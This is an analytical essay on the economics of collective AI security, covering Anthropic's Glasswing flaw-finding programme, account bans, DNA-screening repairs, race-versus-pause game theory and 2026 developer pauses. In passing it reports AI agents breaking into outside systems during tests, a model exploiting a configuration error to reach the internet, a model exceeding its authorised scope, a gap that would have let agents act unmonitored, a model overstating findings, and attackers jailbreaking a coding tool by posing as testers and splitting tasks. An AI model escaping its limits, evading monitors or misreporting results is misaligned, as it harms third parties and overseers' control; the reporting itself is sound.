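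Anthropic used a model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They judged 1,587 to be real and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Most of the flaws they reviewed were therefore real, but the model had often overstated their severity.

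Repairs were much slower. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write the fixes.

In October, Anthropic published larger totals. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning found another 5,500. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations, and that the partners and Anthropic had released just over 9,300 patches. One patch can fix several flaws, so these numbers do not show what share of the flaws remains unfixed.

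Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Scaling up from the 33 organisations that answered the survey to the 200 or so in the programme gives roughly that figure, but the estimate would be too high if those 33 had the most to report.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of its vulnerability disclosures for open-source code, which it last updated on November 2. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first figures to a public mailing list in May.

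| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if nobody reported another. This estimate is rough because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, some minor flaws may never be worth fixing, and Anthropic removed duplicates from the count of reports in November. Still, none of these corrections is likely to reduce the estimate to a few months.

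Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has followed the programme since April, gives a harsher outside assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, a repair rate of about 0.6 per cent. He also traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's entries, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

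The 0.6 per cent is misleading because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the larger number as every crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, before anyone had checked it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 4,866 flaws as reported and 217 as fixed. Together these almost equal the dashboard's 5,087 reported flaws, so the fair comparison is between the ledger's fix rate of 4 per cent (217 out of about 5,080) and the dashboard's 12 per cent. Anthropic's published definitions do not explain this threefold difference, and the company did not answer Poireault's request for comment.

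Garrity is more convincing about the work that the programme creates. Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up, so in October it launched a free scanning service that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, have assessed 25 of these reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Curl is a single, unusually well-examined project, but this result is far from the 94 per cent of findings that Anthropic now lists as true. That figure covers only findings that an outside firm has reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

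The low number of exploited flaws could mean that defenders repaired the important flaws in time or that few of the flaws were ever worth attacking, so it supports neither side.

### Who benefited from Glasswing

Repairs to shared libraries were a public good that helped even rival AI developers. But partners found most of the flaws in the October totals, and they worked largely on their own systems, which protected mainly themselves and their customers.

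Repairs also came faster where the owner of the code gained from them, as the theory of public goods predicts. Customers of Claude Security, a paid scanning tool that ran on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Partners feared that attackers would target them if their findings leaked, so their agreements with Anthropic at first included confidentiality terms, according to Reuters reporter Babu. Anthropic later loosened the terms, and partners may now share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the press, within the usual limits on revealing unrepaired flaws.

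The $100 million in credits also paid chiefly for finding flaws, which was already cheap, while the bottleneck was the people needed to check and fix them. Donations came to only $4 million. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support towards repair. Its new August fund offers $35 million for patching open-source projects and automating repairs, but again as credits for its own model rather than wages for maintainers.

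### How long the head start lasted

Keeping a dangerous model from the public helps only until somebody else releases one like it. In June 2026, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 at the earliest) and might release them without safeguards.

Sources disagree about how far ahead Anthropic was to begin with. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier flatly denies that the model finds flaws better than others do. The two claims are about different skills, since the institute measured whether a model could carry out a full attack, not how well it found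 flaws. Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic's lead in finding flaws was short. VulnCheck noticed in June that maintainers had patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them, and that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed one in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. In November, Anthropic listed three models' scores on a test of simulated attacks: 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, 61.7 per cent for its own Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.2. Each company's score comes from different tasks, so the near-tie only hints that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic's previous model.

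OpenAI opened its own programme for vetted defenders in February 2026, two months before Anthropic's Glasswing. By June it was running what Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls a similar two-tier system. This doesn't look like a volunteer's dilemma, because each company needed restrictions on its own model, which the other's restrictions would not stop anyone from misusing. Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, joined Glasswing as partners and used Anthropic's model to repair their own products, and Anthropic supplied the credits.

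From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will publish serious software flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company argues that long secrecy made sense when nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, but that other models are increasingly able to do so.

The argument depends on the speed of rediscovery. If attackers have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a given flaw, it has an 86 per cent chance of remaining unknown to them for three months, and early publication would end that protection. If the chance is 30 per cent a month, the figure falls to 34 per cent, and a warning to users may be worth more than secrecy. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery, but Help Net Security gives no rate.

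The harm from early publication falls mostly on others. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out the many flaws that nobody had patched yet, so a 30-day deadline may be less generous than it seems. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and internet protocols, and it tries to include a fix with each report. Even so, early publication risks the unilateralist's curse.

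### Closing attackers' accounts

Developers had been acting against individual attackers well before Glasswing. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent ten days tracing the activity to a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes attempts to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

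The operators told the model that it was working for a security firm testing a client's defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The model also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic closed the accounts, informed the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

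Anthropic was not among the victims, but its reputation would have suffered if its product had become known as a tool for attackers. Acting required only an investigating team's time and the loss of whatever the attackers were paying. Other large developers do the same. OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced in February 2024 that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, and OpenAI has published regular reports on such closures since. Free riding is no obstacle to measures like these, because a company benefits from protecting its own reputation at little expense regardless of what its rivals do.

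Closing an account mainly protects one developer's model. Informing the victims and publishing the methods used also helps others, but companies have less incentive to do this. Suppose that closing an account costs a developer $1,000 and is worth $3,000 to it. Sharing details that would let four rivals recognise the group behind it costs another $1,000, and is worth $500 to the developer and $2,000 to each rival. The five companies would together gain $8,500 at a cost of $1,000, but the developer would lose $500, so it keeps the details to itself.

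Anthropic's public report described the attackers' methods at length but left out technical traces, such as internet addresses, that others could have used to search their own systems. Security researchers criticised the omission. The company may have had good reasons for it, such as protecting an investigation, and it may have shared the traces privately. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats with one another, which is one way to make sharing worthwhile for everyone.

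### Where banned attackers go

Anthropic did not report where the group went next, and it could hardly have known, since it sees only its own accounts. To measure displacement, several developers would have to compare what they observed before and after a ban. OpenAI's October 2025 report offers some evidence that switching developers is easy. It described operators who used ChatGPT alongside other companies' models, so they would already have had alternatives if OpenAI had closed their accounts.

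Attackers who switch to another company's model expose themselves to another security team. They can avoid this by switching to an open-weight model, though they give up some quality. The quality gap has been small. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months.

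If open-weight models trail the best commercial models by four to eight months, one matching the best model on sale in September 2025 would have appeared between January and May 2026. The lag estimates date from late 2025 and concern general ability, so the lag in cyberattacks may be different. Skilled use of a model also depends on the software around it. The espionage group had built its software to work with Claude Code and would have had to adapt it for an open-weight model.

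A ban can reduce harm even if the people banned switch to another model. Suppose a gang would do $10 million of damage with the best model and $6 million with the best open-weight one. Banning it prevents $4 million of damage until open-weight models catch up, even if it switches at once. This benefit is temporary, and it shrinks as the lag between the best models and open-weight ones shortens. It lasts only if defenders use the time to fix the vulnerabilities that the next model will be able to exploit, so account bans are much more valuable alongside a programme like Glasswing than alone.

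### The repair of DNA screening

The third case concerns the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with lists of dangerous sequences, such as the genes for toxins. AI tools for designing proteins can rewrite such a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar while the protein may still work. In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft, an AI developer, began to test whether rewritten sequences would get past the screening.

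*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Science* two years later. The researchers used openly available design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, all on a computer, and submitted them to four screening programs, which missed many of them. The researchers told the programs' makers and worked with them and with DNA suppliers on patches before making the problem public. The patched programs caught on average 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work like the original proteins.

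Microsoft does not sell synthetic DNA, and its expected loss from a biological attack is a tiny share of the world's. But it was connected to the problem because it had released a protein-design model, EvoDiff, as open-source software in 2023. The work took a small team's time over many months, and Microsoft also gave money to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, to control access to the sensitive data. This expense was trivial relative to the company's revenue. A party that receives very little of the benefit can still find an action worthwhile if it costs almost nothing, and reputation or professional curiosity may be enough to persuade it to act.

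The benefit was close to a pure public good. The repaired programs better protected every supplier that used them and everyone an attacker might have harmed. One team's discovery was enough, as under the best-shot rule. But suppliers must use the repair widely for it to work, because an attacker can order from whichever supplier screens least. When the paper appeared, few countries required suppliers to screen at all.

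The remaining 3 per cent also matters more than it seems. If each variant independently had a 3 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who ordered 20 would have a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one through. In practice, variants of one protein resemble each other, so the chances are not independent. The 19 or so alarms would also give a supplier good reason to call the police. The attacker would then have to produce a working protein from the variant that got through, which nobody attempted in this study.

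Microsoft found the problem and brought together the other collaborators, most of which were screening companies and DNA suppliers. These companies had the most at stake and more direct reasons to help fix it than other AI developers did. A supplier that ships a toxin gene by mistake, for example, may lose its business. The Glasswing maintainers receive far more reports and have no comparable income from the software they repair.

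### The letter of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies published an open letter on collective cyber defence. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, security companies such as CrowdStrike, and banks such as Citi and Capital One. The companies warned of a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put hospitals, water plants and other public services at severe risk.

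According to Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, the signatories recommended that organisations make cyber defence a priority for their leaders and replace outdated systems. They said security companies should get AI-based defences to the operators of critical infrastructure, governments should pay for stronger protection of public services, and AI developers should provide responsible access to their models and help with using them. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* adds that the developers should fund training and secure their models adequately.

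Neither account mentions a sum of money, a deadline, a penalty, or a task that any named company agreed to do. The letter therefore committed its signatories to nothing an outsider could hold them to. Unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who made pledges they could break, the companies promised no amount that they could fall short of.

Even without penalties, a letter could resolve a volunteer's dilemma, but only if it named who would act. The August letter divides the work among kinds of organisation, so a hospital looking for help can learn from it that AI companies should provide it, but not which one will. The letter also proposes measuring how many organisations are protected and how quickly they contain attacks. If the signatories published those figures each year for each company, it would be much harder to sign and do nothing.

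It is also hard to find an action that the letter caused. Anthropic announced its $35 million fund on August 21, six days before the letter appeared. In October it added three levels of access for vetted defenders, but it had already said in August that it would expand its access programme. The letter may have encouraged smaller signatories, whose decisions attract less attention. For the large developers, it looks more like a description of what they were already doing, with a request that governments and customers do more.

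### Is it only marketing?

Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust results it will not release. Garrity suspected an overhyped marketing campaign from the start, although he thinks AI is an effective tool for finding flaws. They have a point about the incentives, because saying a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and since August, customers on its enterprise plans have been able to pay to have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code.

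Critics made a similar complaint about the espionage report. They argued that a company that sells access to closed models gains when people fear what attackers can do with open ones.

None of this shows that the protection is worthless, and the theory gives no reason to expect a company to act without private gain. Suppose a programme costs a developer $100 million and prevents $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would have borne 0.5 per cent, or $50 million. The developer would not pay for the programme on that ground alone, but it would if the programme also brought in $60 million of profit from new customers. Sandler and Arce made the same point about governments.

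But this reply can explain too much. If reputation and sales count as benefits, almost any company action fits the theory after the fact. The specific prediction was that the party with the most to lose from the threat would act while the others protected themselves. The developer that acted was not the main victim in any of the three cases. Anthropic had a model that others lacked, only the companies that closed accounts could close them, and Microsoft's researchers happened to understand both protein design and its dangers. Small burdens and private gains explain these actions better than unequal harm does.

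The motive also affects what kind of protection a company provides, because a developer that acts partly to win customers will prefer measures that attract attention and sales. Finding thousands of flaws attracts more attention than paying someone to maintain an old library, and scanning a large customer's code brings in more money than scanning a volunteer's. Anthropic does scan volunteers' code for free, and its shift towards repair since June is evidence against the claim that its work is only marketing. But the 4,458 reported flaws that still had no known patch in November were all in open-source software, where many of those who have to write the fixes are unpaid.

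## Will a developer slow down alone?

When one developer repairs a flaw in shared software, its rivals have no reason to undo the repair, but they can easily cancel the benefit of its restraint. If a developer stops training more capable models because the next one might be dangerous, a rival can train a similar model a few months later and win over the first developer's customers during the pause. A developer also pays for a repair once, whereas it loses sales and progress for as long as a pause lasts.

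Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, modelled this choice as two developers deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. Participants at an AI safety meeting he attended in October had disagreed about whether the race was a prisoner's dilemma. In his game, a developer that goes ahead gains 1 but adds expected damage of *r* to each developer, including itself.

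| | Other developer goes ahead | Other developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| One developer goes ahead | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| One developer stops | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

A developer that goes ahead gains 1 and adds *r* to its own losses, whatever its rival does. Going ahead is therefore the dominant strategy if *r* is below 1. Each developer ends with 1 − 2*r* if both go ahead and 0 if both stop, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 3/4, for example, both go ahead and each ends with −1/2. A developer stops alone only if *r* exceeds 1, because its own project then does it more harm than good.

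Stopping is a protective action in which a developer gives up 1 to spare each developer, itself included, a loss of *r*. Sandler and Arce's first table, where a side gave up 6 to strike and each side gained 4, is the same game with an *r* of 2/3. But Conitzer's game includes only the two developers' losses. If *r* is 0.4, both are content to go ahead, even if each project would also do ten times as much damage to everyone else.

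### When one developer has more to lose

Conitzer considers only the case where both developers have the same *r*, but the game can be extended to unequal values. Suppose each project does 1.5 units of damage to developer A and 0.4 to developer B, perhaps because A's customers are more exposed.

| | B goes ahead | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A goes ahead | −2, 0.2 | −0.5, −0.4 |
| A stops | −1.5, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

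A stops and B goes ahead, regardless of what the other does. As in the counterterrorism models, the hardest-hit party acts alone, but here it gains much less. By stopping, A improves its own result from −2 to −1.5 and B's from 0.2 to 0.6, but A still bears the full 1.5 of damage from B's project. B would give up only 0.6 by stopping too, so A could pay B to stop and still come out ahead.

In another extension, the projects differ in how dangerous they are. A careful developer's project does 0.3 of damage to each developer, and a careless one's does 1.5. The careful developer goes ahead because stopping would reduce the damage it suffers by only 0.3. The careless developer has a reason to stop, provided it knows how dangerous its project is. So a developer that is very worried about its rivals' projects but thinks its own is fairly safe has little reason to slow down alone.

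### When a second project adds no danger

In the game so far, each project adds its own danger. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, where self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, so two projects are no riskier than one. If the rival goes ahead, a developer gets 1 − *r* by going ahead too and −*r* by stopping, so going ahead is better by 1 no matter how large *r* is.

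If *r* exceeds 1, both developers stopping is an equilibrium, but so is both going ahead. When *r* is 3/2, each gets −1/2 if both go ahead, while a developer that stops alone gets −3/2. Conitzer compares them to neighbours who both light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour's candles will burn the house down anyway, the other is better off lighting some too. Conitzer thinks only habit could lead both neighbours to light candles, for instance because they had always lit smaller ones safely.

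He expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. If a second project added half as much danger as the first, a developer would stop alone only if *r* exceeded 2. The more the projects' dangers overlap, the less a developer reduces the total danger by stopping alone.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar result for two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could replace human thought in most or all economic and military work. One country will certainly develop it first, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other *B*, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*. Accelerating is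 dominant if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected reward by 24. The table shows what a country expects to receive when the shared cost is below 24 and when it is above 24.

| | Shared cost of 15 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 69 | 54 |
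| Both accelerate | 45 | 30 |
| Only the other accelerates | 21 | 6 |

With a cost of 15, a country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. With a cost of 30, a country prefers to stay at the baseline if it trusts the other to do the same, but it still accelerates if the other does. Even a cost of 1,000 would not change that, because one country accelerating is enough to cause all of it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if a second country's acceleration increased the danger.

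*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on superintelligent AI, considers a race whose winner might lose control of its system. An agreement not to build becomes stable once the probability of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. One commenter objected that powerful people might hope the technology would save them from dying of old age, which would raise *W* and so the threshold. In this game too, a side that expects the other to build does better by building, even above the threshold, unless catastrophe is certain.

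### Does the size of the catastrophe matter?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, draws the bleakest conclusion. Tan assumes that one of two players will deploy AGI first and take most of the reward. The system is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise both players lose *D*. The first to deploy also pays *I*. If *V* is the value of a safe system and *S* is the share of it that goes to the follower, the payoffs are

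leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large the catastrophe would be. But the leader expects a net gain only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*], and that threshold rises with *D*. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

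For example, let *π* be 0.8, *I* be 8 and *D* be 200, and suppose the follower gains nothing from the system. Players prefer leading to following once the system is worth more than 10, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 60. At a value of 40, the leader expects −16 and the follower −40, so both players try to lead even though the leader expects a loss. If the catastrophe were five times as bad, the suicide region would run from 10 to 260 instead of from 10 to 60.

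The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. If the players could rely on each other to wait, each would get 0, which is better than −16, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so a player must expect its opponent to carry on. The model shows why a player with that expectation would not stop alone, but it does not rule out both players stopping together.

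Tan also considers players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's. Each has an extra reason to go first, worth *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With a *D* of 200 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, this "saviour premium" is 20. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first even if the system were worth nothing. Unlike in the basic model, a worse catastrophe makes the player hurry more. Both rivals can reason this way, though at most one can be right about having the safer system. Tan cites past statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

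### When the leader can slow down

In practice, developers can slow down a little, watch what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety, which includes research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g*, above zero but below full speed. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capabilities at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate *β*.

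Suppose *α* is 40 per cent a year, *β* is 20 per cent and safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that slows to the pace of safety loses half its progress, and so 20 percentage points of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets 10 of those points back, because the rival is no longer pulling so far ahead. Slowing down therefore costs a firm 10 points a year if both firms do it and 20 if it does so alone. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster once capabilities are ahead of safety, and the firms start level, Fudenberg and Koh's results reduce to comparing that risk with these two costs.

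| Risk of disaster while racing | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 10–20% a year | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 20% a year | Keeping pace with safety, but not permanent racing |

The general limits are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these limits, both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety, but neither can achieve this by slowing down if the other is determined to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing, and earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. Above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because each safe month is worth more to it than the ground it loses.

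In the model, unlike in Conitzer's second game, the danger depends on the more advanced firm. If the leader pauses, the danger stops growing until the follower catches up. A pause by the follower lets the leader earn more without reducing the danger. A lone pause is therefore worth more when the developer that pauses has a long lead. However, a leader already too far ahead of safety will keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

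Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, since the firms then give up less growth, but secrecy makes it harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between the development of a model inside a firm and its release, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. At the discount rate of 30 per cent and disaster risk of 11 per cent a year used above, joint restraint is possible under their formula only if the delay is no longer than about six months. At a risk of 15 per cent, the delay can be as long as about three years.

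The model assumes that both firms know the risk and agree on it, which is not true of any two AI developers. It also assumes that they care about disaster only because it would end their profits, so they would ignore a danger that killed many people but left both firms in business. Firms that cared about such harm would find it easier to slow down, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. The model includes only two firms, and a third that joined the race while they slowed down would presumably make slowing down harder.

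### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

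The exception makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a pause by a firm without a lead does not reduce the danger. But it also makes the pledge lapse when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic had evidently decided not to slow down alone while a rival was level with it.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their work later in the year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until October 1, according to The Straits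 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

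These pauses protected other organisations that the agents might have attacked, and no rival could undo that part of the benefit, because the danger came from the developer's own systems. But they are poor evidence that developers will hold back for the common good. A developer whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits, lost customers and government investigations, so its project becomes much more harmful to the developer itself. In Conitzer's terms, its *r* rises above 1 until it fixes the fault. He would expect such a developer to stop even if it cared nothing for anyone else.

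The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI resumed training once it had tightened its own security and cut off internet access, rather than waiting for safety research in general to catch up. The September pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI also may not have been entirely free to choose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring, argues that OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general covered these decisions, including how quickly to resume training.

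Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not deter developers from racing. OpenAI stopped more than once, so this prediction is closer to the truth if it means that developers will soon carry on than if it means that they will not stop at all. Shelving a release also restrains a developer less than halting training, since the developer can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one.

The September pause did produce something of lasting use to others. To test its new defences, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI reported the flaw. Rivals that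 kept training during the pause also benefited from the repair.

### Amodei's proposal and Meta's answer

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes the essay's three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

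Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down by itself. A company's support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of what it would do, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would endorse joint restraint, which it prefers to a race, and still gain by breaking the agreement. Support would be stronger evidence in a coordination game, where a company that believed the others would slow down would want to do so too. It is unclear from the companies' statements which game they think they are playing.

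Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to a September ETV Bharat report, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. On this view, each developer should hold back its own model when it finds a problem. That is enough if the dangers come from faults that a developer can find and has reason to fix. It does not address Amodei's worry that the general pace may be too fast for everyone even when each model seems acceptable to its maker.

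Whether one company's refusal ruins a joint slowdown depends on how the projects' dangers combine. In a five-developer version of Conitzer's first game, each project is worth 1 to its developer and does 0.4 of damage to each of the five. A developer that stops alone loses 0.6. If three stop together, each gives up 1 and avoids 1.2, so they gain even if the other two continue. Those two gain 1.2 each and give up nothing, and any of the three would do even better by leaving the agreement. If a single project is enough to cause the whole disaster, the three gain nothing from stopping unless the other two also stop.

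### Embedded evaluators

A company can let evaluators in without slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh argue that this helps because rivals learn sooner whether the company is racing, which makes it safer for them to hold back. They suggest an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, could shorten or eliminate the delay before a rival learns of hidden progress. Anthropic could take this step alone because it costs little compared with a pause, and it may reassure investors as the company prepares to go public.

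METR published the first detailed outside assessment of Anthropic's pace, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and reports that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read the findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its scaling policy.

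So the company whose head called for a slower pace was speeding up. Amodei may still have been sincere, because he had asked for a joint slowdown, and a developer that would gladly stop with its rivals may do best to race until they agree. But the speedup counts against the idea that concern about the danger is enough to make a developer slow down first.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the assessment, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish added that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give rivals a roadmap. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that sees information about a firm's progress learns only whether the firm is racing. The model leaves out the possibility that the rival also learns how to go faster. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by publishing how fast a company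 is moving but not how. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders then have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

McCandlish said the METR study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. Work on the study had begun well before then. He gave no date for the evaluators to start.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because the assessors do not have the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord it signed at the White House and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign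 that the company may be retreating from that promise, though he hopes the first phase will lead to full access.

A rival deciding whether to slow down would need an evaluator with enough access to check a company's claims and to notice a training run the company had not mentioned. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

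## When do states act alone, and when do they only deter?

METR and Redwood Research could review OpenAI's systems only because the company gave them access. Governments usually need the same permission to test a model, but they can fund the work with taxes, and they can also use search warrants, export bans and air strikes. When a state uses more forceful means, others may resist rather than free ride, which is a drawback of acting alone.

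### Testing models at public expense

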